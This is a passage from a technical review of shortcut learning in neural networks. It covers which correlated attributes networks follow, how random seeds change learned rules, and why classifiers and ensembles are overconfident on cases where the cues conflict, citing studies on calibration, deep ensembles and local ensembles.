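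That 95.4% means the tie was not exact, and using the digits gave a slightly lower loss. The result was the same in the synthetic data, where the tie was exact. In a further experiment, the linear attribute could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the seven-band attributes could predict all of them. Six fully connected networks, chosen after a search over training settings, scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. Scrambling the linear attribute reduced their accuracy to 50%, so they had followed the simple rule even though the labels contained evidence against it.

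### How available an attribute is

Counting cuts works for synthetic numbers, but the cuts that separate cars from trucks are hard to count. Hermann and Lampinen instead measured how much an untrained network already reveals about an attribute. Even with random weights, a network turns an image into a list of internal numbers, and a simple linear decoder may be able to read the colour or shape from that list.

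Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In two standard untrained networks, decoders read colour best, then shape, then texture. The researchers then trained networks on images in which two of these attributes were completely correlated. After training on colour and shape, decoders could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well, and in some layers shape was harder to read than before training. After training on shape and texture, shape was easier to read than texture. Both results matched the order in the untrained networks, so a developer could have predicted before training which attribute would be easier to read.

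A decoder shows what information a network contains, but the network may not use that information to choose its labels. A second experiment tested the labels directly. Each input had 32 binary digits. Half carried an easy attribute, and the other half carried a hard one that required the network to combine digits. The network relied more on the easy attribute even though it matched the correct label only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the hard one.

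Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained three types of network on simple drawn objects in three classes, using ten different initialisations for each type. Attributes such as colour, shape and size were completely correlated in the training sets, so the researchers used objects that mixed these attributes to see which rule each network followed. All three types followed colour almost perfectly. When the mixed objects were labelled by any other attribute, two of the types got about a third of them right, which is what a pure colour rule would score. The third type also responded somewhat to size, shape and orientation.

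On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, then on age. No single attribute dominated, but the order was the same for all three types of network and across initialisations. The three attributes together did not explain the networks' perfect accuracy on aligned faces, which suggests that the networks also used something that nobody had labelled. When the researchers left out the leading attribute, the networks relied most on size for the drawn objects and on gender for the faces.

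Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by descriptional complexity, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Earlier theoretical work had found that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. Their own measurements fit this explanation, since simpler attributes tended to rank higher. But the length of a description depends on the language used, as Goodman's "grue" showed, and how simple a rule is for a network similarly depends on its architecture. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) give the example of a white patch placed on the left or right of an image depending on whether the digit is odd or even. A network that combines parts of an image without recording where they were can't use this patch, but an ordinary fully connected network can.

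Murali and colleagues measured difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its answer settles. They joined pairs of images as Shah and colleagues had done, trained a standard network, ResNet-18, and blanked out the top half of each test image. The network should still do well if it uses the bottom half, but should be right about half the time if it depends on the top half.

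| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy with the top half blank |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95 ± 0.30% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75 ± 2.96% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30 ± 1.08% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48 ± 2.64% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.50 ± 0.66% |
| Characters with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.78 ± 20.03% |

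The network followed the easier half in the first five pairs. If the designers had intended the bottom half to determine the label, the photographs' correlation with the label would have been harmless and that of the digits above clothing harmful, although both matched the labels perfectly. In the last pair, both halves are easy, and the result varied greatly over four runs. The two-weight model implies such variation near a tie, but four runs of one pair are weak evidence for the model.

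### When predictive power and availability conflict

An attribute's predictive power is how reliably it indicates the label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied the two separately. Their inputs contained two hidden numbers, an intended one that gave the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut. They made the shortcut more available by multiplying it, as when *a* exceeds *b* in the two-weight model. They then compared each trained network with the best possible classifier for the data. The score was zero if both relied equally on the shortcut and up to 1 if the network relied on it more.

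When both attributes were right 90% of the time, networks relied too much on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they relied mainly on this shortcut even when it predicted the label less well. In one setting, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as large as the other attribute, deeper networks were more biased toward it. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the larger shape also influenced ResNet-18's answers more than its predictive power justified. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks use backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

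Linear models showed hardly any of this bias, which seems to conflict with the two-weight model, since that model is linear and follows the larger attribute. The results differ because the data differ. When attributes predict the label correctly at most 90% of the time, the classes overlap and one pair of weights has the lowest loss. If one attribute is 64 times as large, training can give it a weight 1/64 as large and reach the same predictions. When attributes predict the labels perfectly, no pair of weights has the lowest loss, because larger weights always reduce it further. The result then depends on the path training takes, which depends on scale. A linear model can therefore be almost unbiased on noisy data but strongly biased on completely correlated data.

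Availability may also depend on predictive power. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability from a network's behaviour and found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label increased. In pictures of birds that contained several shortcuts, the measure could miss one that the network learned later than the others.

Training history also affects which rule a network follows. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid artificial textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and varied how often the texture matched the object. They then tested classifiers on photographs where the object and texture indicated different classes. The results below are for classifiers trained on top of seven fixed image representations.

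| How often texture matched the label in training | Test images labelled by object | Test images labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

At 100%, where texture and object were completely correlated, making the texture more opaque had an effect like that of increasing *a*. The classifiers followed the texture on 60.3% of these test images at the faintest setting and on 90.3% at the strongest. Blurring or otherwise degrading the pictures did not help as long as the texture still predicted the label.

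Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. When texture matched the label only 10% of the time in the first stage, the networks finished that stage following texture on 6.8% of the conflicting images. After a single pass through a second training set, in which texture predicted the label very reliably, they followed texture on 82.7% of them. After 48 passes the share was 100%, whatever the first stage had been.

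The two-weight model suggests one explanation. Early training can leave the weights tilted toward the object, but further training on correlated images keeps increasing *c*. If texture is the larger attribute, its advantage eventually exceeds any fixed tilt. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and real networks can also unlearn what the first stage taught them. Park and colleagues conclude that removing the shortcut at the start gives no lasting protection, so developers need to keep it unreliable throughout training.

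Architecture also affected the outcome. In a related experiment with digits, Park and colleagues trained two small networks on images whose textures perfectly predicted the labels, then trained them for one pass on the second training set. A convolutional network followed the texture on 90.1% of conflicting images, while an attention-based network did so on 40.1%.

### Changing only the seed

The studies so far mostly report averages over a few runs. Other researchers have trained many copies of a network, changing only the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on held-out photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They averaged 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary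 photographs was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on the altered ones.

Average accuracy does not show all the disagreement between copies of a network. ObjectNet is a collection showing familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from the classes that also appear in ObjectNet, and on 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs. Pretraining on a much larger collection reduced these figures to 9.4% and 25.3%, but accuracy then varied five times as much between copies on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs.

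D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical systems. Ten networks that detect eye disease differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on standard test pictures. Ten networks for skin conditions varied in accuracy within some skin types, but for most types small samples could explain the differences. The researchers describe the skin results as exploratory.

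These tests show that the seed affects behaviour outside the training distribution, but most of them don't identify which rule each network follows. D'Amour and colleagues came closer with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained 100 versions, built from five pretraining runs, to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings. Each version then compared sentences about people in various professions with the same sentences about "a man" or "a woman". The correlation between a version's preference for one or the other and the share of women working in each profession in the United States was 0.7 in some versions and only 0.3 in others. On the ordinary test, all versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90.

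*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) shows that the random seed can change which rule a network learns. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT on a large collection of sentence pairs to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. All copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. Their accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. But on pairs with the same words and different meanings, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. A copy that scores zero has learned to predict that one sentence implies the other when they share the same words.

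*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among these copies. One uses grammatical structure with some success, and the other treats a sentence much like an unordered collection of words. The paper cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. In the two-weight model, by contrast, *d* can take any value without changing the loss, and one rule changes gradually into the other. If the basins are separate, a small difference early in training could determine which rule a network ends up following.

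McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT has many solutions that are equally attractive to a learner with weak biases, and that more consistent results may require stronger biases. The training data may also play a part, as a later paper on grammatical rules, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), suggests in its subtitle, "Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization".

Seeds may matter less in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size, and measured how much their probabilities for the next word differed between seeds. The models became more alike during the first few hundred training steps, when they mainly learned how common each word is, then diverged as they began to use context. After about 2,000 steps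 the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. The researchers used text from the same kind of collection as the training data, so agreement there doesn't establish agreement on mixed cases. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT also agreed closely on ordinary sentence pairs. The largest model in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison was small by 2025 standards.

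### Systematic bias or chance

The strongest evidence for systematic bias comes from many training runs on data in which the attributes were completely correlated. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained 100 copies of ResNet-18 on each of three datasets without trying to make the networks differ. In each case, all 100 followed the same attribute: colour on the drawn objects, ethnicity on one set of faces, and pale skin instead of face shape on another. If the runs were independent, the true share of exceptions is probably below 3% for each dataset. But the researchers assigned each network to the attribute that best explained its answers, so a network could count as following ethnicity while also using gender.

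These experiments may exaggerate how often one attribute dominates. Colour is extremely easy for an image network to learn, and researchers chose it partly because they could define and control it. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023) note that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly synthetic data because its features are easier to define. In ordinary photographs or text, competing attributes may be closer in difficulty.

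The studies of seeds suggest that trained networks have a systematic bias. None of McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies got more than 66.2% of the reversed sentences right. The seed changed how strongly a copy relied on shared words, but all the copies relied on them to some degree. Pixelation lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies by 56 points on average, while the seed changed it by only two or three. Part of that drop must come from detail that pixelation destroys, so it can't all count as bias toward a rule.

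A reasonable reading of the evidence is that bias dominates when one attribute is much more available than the other, and chance matters more when the two are similarly available. The two-weight model behaves this way, and Murali and colleagues' results fit it. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence that two attributes are similarly available is that the seeds disagree. It needs a measure of availability that doesn't depend on the outcome, such as Hermann and Lampinen's decoders in untrained networks. For BERT, that would mean measuring how easily shared words and grammatical structure can be decoded from the pretrained model before training the 100 copies. If shared words were far easier to decode, the wide spread in McCoy and colleagues' results would count against this explanation.

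## Confidence on mixed cases

A network that follows the face rule classifies the smiling face marked SAD as positive and gives that answer a probability. People may use this probability to decide which answers to check by hand, so they may never check a confident one. A model is usually called overconfident if it is right less often than its confidence implies. Checking that requires a correct label, and this image has none until someone chooses between the rules. Overconfidence here means more confidence than the labelled data warrant, which can be judged before anyone chooses a rule.

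### How much confidence the labels support

Four rules fit the faces and words. Two of them label the smiling face marked SAD as positive, and two label it as negative. A learner that weighted all four equally would assign each label a probability of 50%.

That figure depends partly on which rules are included in the average. Suppose the positive training images also had red frames and the negative ones blue frames, and a new image shows a smiling face and the word HAPPY in a blue frame. Averaging all 64 rules that fit the training images again gives a 50% probability that the new image is positive, but averaging only the three that depend on a single attribute gives 67%. So the labels don't determine an exact probability, but nothing in them justifies 98% either.

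Lee and colleagues make a similar argument about the ε-optimal set, the rules with low loss on the source data. They write that a learner's belief should cover this set as fully as possible, because the source data give no sufficient reason to prefer any rule in it. They connect this to the principle of maximum entropy, under which a learner spreads belief over all the possibilities the evidence leaves open. Their argument requires some weight on many rules, though not equal weight on all of them.

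A trained classifier can end up far from such a spread, with almost as much confidence on a kind of image absent from its training data as on the images it was trained to fit. In the two-weight model, when the seed contributes nothing, an aligned image has the score $c(a^2+b^2)$ and the smiling face marked SAD has the score $c(a^2-b^2)$. If *a* = 3 for the face, *b* = 1 for the word, and training continues until *c* = 0.5, the aligned score is 5 (99.3% confidence) and the mixed score is 4 (98.2%).

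The labels did not produce that 98.2% confidence. If the words were recorded as 9 and −9 instead of 1 and −1, the model would be 98.2% confident in the opposite label when its aligned score reached 5.

### Why training raises confidence

The two-weight model's cross-entropy loss can always be lowered further, so its scores keep rising for as long as training runs. The same is true whenever some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, because doubling all the weights lowers the loss on every example. When an aligned image's score favours the correct label by *m* = 5, the loss is 0.0067, and at *m* = 10 it is 0.000045. Each further point of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

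Mixed-case scores depend on the same weights. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the mixed score is always 80% of the aligned score, so it rises too. The table shows the model's confidence on the smiling face marked SAD for several sizes of the face attribute, with *b* = 1 and no contribution from the seed.

| Size of the face attribute, *a* | Mixed-case confidence when aligned images are at 99.3% | Mixed-case confidence when aligned images are at 99.995% |
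|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 62% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 87% | 97.9% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 99.97% |

Wrong labels would limit this growth. If a random 10% of the labels were wrong, the lowest loss would be at *m* = ln 9, or about 2.2, where the model's confidence on the aligned images is 90%. Its confidence on the mixed case would then be 85% for *a* = 3. Penalizing large weights and stopping early have a similar effect. All of these lower the model's confidence on both aligned and mixed images, but the model still weights the face more heavily by the same proportion.

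### What calibration tests miss

Developers check confidence by measuring calibration, usually with expected calibration error. They group predictions into bins of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin.

On aligned images, the face model with *a* = 3 is always right and 99.3% confident, so its calibration error is only 0.007, in the direction of underconfidence. A model that followed the word just as strongly would have the same error. If one target image in ten is mixed and the labellers meant the word, the face model's accuracy falls to 90% while its average confidence stays at 99.2%. On the mixed images, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 98 points. The word model would remain almost perfectly calibrated. A test on aligned images can't distinguish the two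 models, for the same reason that held-out accuracy can't.

Recalibrating the model on such images can worsen its overconfidence on mixed cases. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides all the model's scores by one number, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out data. If every held-out prediction is already correct, dividing by a smaller number always lowers the loss, so the procedure raises confidence on aligned and mixed cases alike. In practice, some held-out predictions are wrong, and the method then often improves calibration on similar data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) compared many methods as the test data shifted further from the training data. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on ordinary test data and under small shifts. Every method got worse as the shifts grew, but those that account for epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about which rule is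 right) did much better than temperature scaling.

Language models can also be well calibrated while relying heavily on shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, trained five language models, including BERT, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as based on a shortcut if the three words or symbols that contributed most to it were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. On a task that sorts news stories by topic, between 92% and 97% of predictions met this criterion, and all five models had a calibration error of only 0.01. On a task that detects hateful posts, the shares were almost the same, but the errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.48. Bihani and Rayz explain that the shortcuts mostly led to correct answers in the news task but often didn't in the hateful-post task. Calibration error thus depended on whether the shortcuts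 worked in the test data, so a low error was little indication of how much a model relied on them.

Bihani and Rayz also make a stronger claim, that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts. Their figures support it on some tasks. On a test of grammatical acceptability, BERT had both the largest share of shortcut predictions and the lowest calibration error. But on a task that sorts questions by type, BERT had the largest share of shortcut predictions, 97%, and by far the highest calibration error, 0.39. Averaged over all eight tasks, RoBERTa had the lowest error and the second-smallest share of shortcut predictions, the reverse of the claimed pattern. Their definition of a shortcut also includes "awesome" in a positive review, which most people would call a legitimate cue. They did not test any mixed cases.

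### Confidence on mixed photographs

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, came close to measuring this directly. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no annotations each. They chose a label and a second attribute, and kept only the training images in which the two matched. In one training set, for example, every man wore glasses and no woman did. They trained a small image network to predict the label and tested it on 500 aligned and 500 mixed photographs.

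They also checked whether low confidence could identify the mixed photographs. The last column gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen mixed photograph received lower confidence than a randomly chosen aligned one.

| Label and matching attribute | Error on aligned photographs | Error on mixed photographs | AUC of low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male, eyeglasses | 3% | 98% | 0.74 |
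| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.68 |
| Attractive, eyeglasses | 1% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.43 |

The networks evidently followed the glasses and hats. For the first two pairs, their confidence dropped on many mixed photographs, which gave some warning. For the other two pairs, confidence gave no warning and was slightly more often higher on mixed photographs than on unmixed ones.

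The AUC compares confidences but doesn't show how high they were. A network could score 0.74 with confidences of 99.9% on aligned and 99.5% on mixed photographs, or with 99% and 60%. But a network with two labels is always at least 50% confident in its answer, and these networks were right on at most 10% of the mixed photographs, so their average confidence was at least 40 points above their accuracy. Judged by the labels the researchers had chosen, they were overconfident in the ordinary sense. If the researchers had wanted to detect glasses instead, the same answers would have been at least 90% correct for the pairs with glasses.

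Another way to measure the effect is to add a cue to an existing image and compare the probabilities before and after. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) did this with small patterns that appeared in only a few training images, all from one class. The paper's score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern changes the predicted probability of that class by more than a set threshold. Across networks trained with five different seeds, one to three patterned images among at least 50,000 training images were enough for the networks to learn the association. As in the simplified chest-drain case, the cue occurs with only one class, but most images of that class lack it. The score doesn't show whether the probability ended at 60% or 99%.

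### When confidence stays low

Models are not always highly confident on mixed cases. When *a* and *b* are equal in the two-weight model, the mixed score depends only on the seed. If the initial weights are small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the model's confidence on a mixed case is typically about 54%, even after training has raised its confidence on aligned images above 99.99%. With a standard deviation of 1, its confidence on a mixed case is typically about 80%.

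A classifier that keeps the boundary between two labels as far as possible from its training examples will put that boundary through the mixed cases, unless something biases the classifier toward one attribute. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the default when a network has no strong bias toward a single concept. Lee and colleagues observed something similar on a toy problem where each of three attributes was enough to determine the label. Their separately trained models all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

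Ambiguous training data therefore makes a network overconfident on mixed cases only if the network also has a strong preference for one rule. The experiments on simplicity bias suggest that such preferences are common, at least when one attribute is much easier to learn than the other.

### When prior knowledge justifies the answer

High confidence may sometimes be right, because prior knowledge can favour one rule. It does so for the cows and camels: most people shown a cow in the desert would be far more than 50% sure that it is a cow.

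Bayes' rule shows what this argument needs. Compare just the face rule and the word rule. Both predict the training labels perfectly, so the labels multiply the odds between them by one:

$$\frac{P(\text{face rule} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{word rule} \mid \text{labels})} = 1 \times \frac{P(\text{face rule})}{P(\text{word rule})}$$

The examples don't change the odds someone gave the rules before seeing them. If a developer had good reason to be 98% sure that the labellers meant expressions, then 98% is the right confidence for the smiling face marked SAD, and a network that reports 98% is reflecting the developer's knowledge accurately.

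The objection succeeds when the network's preference reflects such knowledge, as it might if the network had learned from many earlier tasks what people tend to mean by their labels. But the two-weight model's preference comes from the units of measurement, and the preferences in the simplicity bias experiments came from ease of learning. In some kinds of task, the rule that is easier to learn might also tend to be the one people mean, but that would need evidence. One test would be to collect many ambiguous tasks, ask the labellers which rule they had in mind, and check whether the network picks the intended rule about 98% of the time when it is 98% confident.

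### What an ensemble can detect

A single network's confidence may not show that other rules would also fit the training data. An ensemble, a group of models trained on the same task, might show this if its members make different predictions. The usual kind is a deep ensemble, whose networks differ only in their random seeds.

The standard measure of disagreement separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when the right rule is known, because the input does not determine the label. A coin toss is an example. Epistemic uncertainty, by contrast, is the kind that more information could remove. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. For two labels with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

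$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0 or 100%. For *M* members that give the positive label probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of their average prediction minus their average entropy:

$$I = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

This difference is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It measures how much a person would learn about the predicted label by finding out which member made the prediction. The table shows three ensembles with two members each.

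| Probability of the positive label | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 2% | 1.00 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.86 bits |
| 98% and 98% | 0.14 bits | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 |

In the first ensemble, the members make confident but conflicting predictions, so the mutual information is high. In the second, they agree, so the mutual information is zero even if both are wrong. In the third, each member assigns the 50% probability that the labels support, but the formula classes all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, as if the label for the smiling face marked SAD were random. The mutual information is therefore zero again, and a user who looked only at that measure would miss the uncertainty.

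So what an ensemble can show about a mixed case depends on how its members treat the attributes:

| How the members treat the attributes | Each member's confidence | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All follow the same attribute | High | Near zero |
| All weigh both about equally | Low | Near zero |
| Some follow one, some the other | High | High |

The last row is the only one where an ensemble reveals something that a single network's confidence would hide. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT may roughly fit this row, since some used grammatical structure and others mostly ignored it. Many image networks seem to belong in the first row. In experiments by Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, for instance, every copy trained on a given dataset followed the same attribute. Even if 3% of possible seeds led to a different attribute, an ensemble of five networks would include at least one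 of them only 14% of the time.

*Shifts* (2021) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that each member of an ensemble explains the data in a functionally different way, so members pick up different spurious correlations and averaging partly cancels them. This has some indirect support, since deep ensembles performed best on most measures in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, although the paper still found much room for improvement. But averaging cancels errors only if the members make different ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which deals with networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that members with very similar solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. It adds that disagreement between members doesn't explicitly compare a new input with the training inputs, so experiments are needed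 to check whether it flags unfamiliar inputs.

Bayesian neural networks can also average over rules. They combine many settings of a network's weights, giving more influence to settings that fit the data better and that were more plausible beforehand, according to a prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) tested this on images of digits in which ten pixels perfectly indicated the class during training. With a standard prior, the Bayesian networks did better than single networks, but for convolutional networks they did significantly worse than deep ensembles, which reached 73% accuracy. A second prior, designed for other kinds of shift, did not help. A prior over weights does not necessarily spread belief over the rules that people might have meant.

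### Disagreement about coloured digits

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, tested whether shortcuts make the members of an ensemble disagree. They began with a dispute about what epistemic uncertainty should measure. For a coin that may be biased, one view is that this uncertainty is greatest when every degree of bias is equally likely. Another is that it is greatest when the coin is known to always land the same way up, but nobody knows which way. Mutual information is consistent with the second view: it is 1 bit for the coin that always lands the same way and 0.28 bits when all degrees of bias are equally likely. The mixed images of faces and words are like the coin that always lands the same way, because each rule gives a certain answer and the answers conflict.

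Wimmer and colleagues proposed that shortcuts produce this second kind of uncertainty. They reasoned that at most one member can have learned the true relationship, so the others must be relying on spurious patterns, and their predictions will conflict.

The researchers sorted handwritten digits into three classes, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and trained ensembles of three small convolutional networks on 10,000 images. In one version they coloured whole images red, green or blue according to class. In another they added a single coloured pixel in the top left corner. This colour cue appeared in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and a further version had no cue. The main test used images of the digit 0 without any cue, and 0 belonged to none of the classes. They repeated each experiment three times and scaled mutual information so that its maximum was 1.

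When colour was present in 95% or 100% of the training images, the networks gave conflicting answers on the zeros, each with almost full confidence, and the mutual information was close to 1. The effect was weaker with colour in half of the images. Without a cue, the ensembles showed varying mixtures of doubt and disagreement, and complete disagreement was rare. The single pixel had an effect similar to that of colour, but weaker. When it appeared in every training image, the members first disagreed and later began to agree again, which Wimmer and colleagues call "a sort of model collapse". Ensembles of five gave similar results for colour, although five members can't all contradict each other with only three classes.

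The plots show only the least confident 20% of predictions, so the typical level of disagreement is hard to judge. But Wimmer and colleagues report that when every training image had colour, the members disagreed completely on virtually all the zeros.

They also measured accuracy on the digits 1 to 9 without the cue, where guessing would give 33%:

| Training images with the cue | Accuracy, colour cue | Accuracy, one-pixel cue |
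|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 87% |
| 95% | 67% | 67% |
| 100% | 41% | 68% |

The 41% suggests that all three members may have relied on colour and still disagreed. If the ensemble could barely read digits without colour, the researchers' explanation, that one member had learned the digits and two had learned the colours, is probably wrong. An uncoloured digit gives a network that relies on colour no clear cue, so its random initial weights may determine which class it picks.

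A mixed case would be a red 8, where the colour indicates one class and the digit another, whereas a white 0 only lacks the colour cue. If all three networks relied on colour, they would disagree on a white 0 but agree on a red 8, with high confidence both times. Wimmer and colleagues accept that shortcuts can exist without disagreement if all members of the ensemble learn the same one. In a further test on the digits 1 to 9 without the colour cue, disagreement was generally weaker, though still high for networks trained with colour in every image. Neither test included misleading colour, so the experiment shows that missing cues can make ensemble members disagree, but not what they do when a cue is present and misleading.

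Wimmer and colleagues also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with unlimited data. That definition doesn't fit complete correlation well, since unlimited aligned images would leave the label of a red 8 just as uncertain. They cite an argument that uncertainty should sometimes count as aleatoric if more data of the same kind can't reduce it. But it seems more useful to call the uncertainty about a red 8 epistemic, because one correctly labelled example could resolve it, whereas no number of labels would make a fair coin predictable.

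### Looking for other rules near one network

Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so Madras and colleagues designed local ensembles to find undetermined predictions by examining a single trained network. They look for small changes to the network's weights that would leave the training loss almost unchanged, and measure how much those changes would alter its answer to a new input. If the answer would change a lot, the training data did not determine it.

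The loss curves steeply when the weights move in some directions and is nearly flat in others, where changes to the weights are harmless. The method takes the gradient of the prediction, which is how much the prediction responds to each weight, and measures the size of the part that lies in the flat directions. In the two-weight model, the flat direction is the one that changes *d*. Moving along it doesn't affect the score of an aligned image, but when *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, it changes the score of the smiling face marked SAD by 1.9 for each unit of movement. The method therefore flags this image as undetermined even though the model is 98.2% confident about it.

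The method was less successful on real photographs. One version uses the gradient of the loss instead of the prediction, computes a result for each possible label, and takes the smaller one. In the CelebA tests, this version separated mixed from aligned photographs with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.68 when the label was "male", but only 0.45 and 0.46 when it was "attractive". These figures closely follow those for plain confidence. Madras and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network becomes more certain. At a confidence of 98.2%, the formula multiplies the result by 0.018, so it hides the ambiguity much as confidence does. The version based on the prediction avoided that pattern but also did badly, with AUCs of 0.36 and 0.54 for "male" and 0.52 and 0.58 for "attractive".

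The method worked better on tables of numbers. Madras and colleagues added columns that were fixed combinations of two existing columns in the training data, then broke that link in some of the test data. Local ensembles detected the broken links better than methods that measure how far an input lies from known data. On four ordinary datasets, their scores also correlated with the spread among 20 separately trained networks, at between 0.50 and 0.87. But small changes to one network's weights can reach only nearby rules. If the face rule and the word rule lie in separate basins of the loss, as the two groups of BERT copies seem to, a local search that starts from one may never find the other. Madras and colleagues accept that their method does not replace full ensembles, which can detect such distant alternatives.

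### Giving each member its own bias

Ordinary ensembles can also show less epistemic uncertainty when their networks are larger. They ought to show more, because a larger network can represent more of the rules that fit a dataset. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten networks on three image datasets and compared each network size with the next smaller one. The larger networks showed more uncertainty in none of the comparisons on one dataset and in only 15% and 17% on the other two. Usually they agreed with each other more than the smaller networks did. An ensemble samples the rules that training tends to return, and that sample can become less varied even as the number of rules that fit the data grows.

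Their remedy, the conflictual loss, assigns each member a class and has the effect of adding one fake example with that label for every 20 real ones. The real labels outweigh the fake ones when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce, the members lean toward different classes and so disagree. With this loss, smaller networks had lower uncertainty than larger ones in at least 96% of comparisons on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, average mutual information rose from 0.10 to 0.51 while accuracy stayed at about 62%.

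Fellaji and colleagues did not test completely correlated attributes, and the two-weight model suggests that the remedy would help little in that case. The fake labels belong to the same aligned images as the real ones, so they still move the weights only along the direction (*a*, *b*) and can't make a member rely more on the word than on the face. If the model also has a constant term, the fake labels can shift it, which moves all of a member's answers toward its favoured class.

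Suppose *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, and one member favours the positive class and the other the negative class. If each trains until its scores for images of the class it favours reach 5 in the right direction, the two members give the positive label probabilities of 98.5% and 90% for the smiling face marked SAD. Their mutual information is 0.03 bits, compared with 0.86 bits for two members that follow different attributes. Longer training would widen the gap, but very slowly. Methods that train the members to disagree on unlabelled mixed images act directly on the empty cells.

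## Few-shot learners trained on many tasks

A network would be justified in being 90% confident about a smiling face marked SAD if it had good evidence that people who label such images usually mean the expression. The few images in a support set can't provide that evidence, but earlier tasks might. Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

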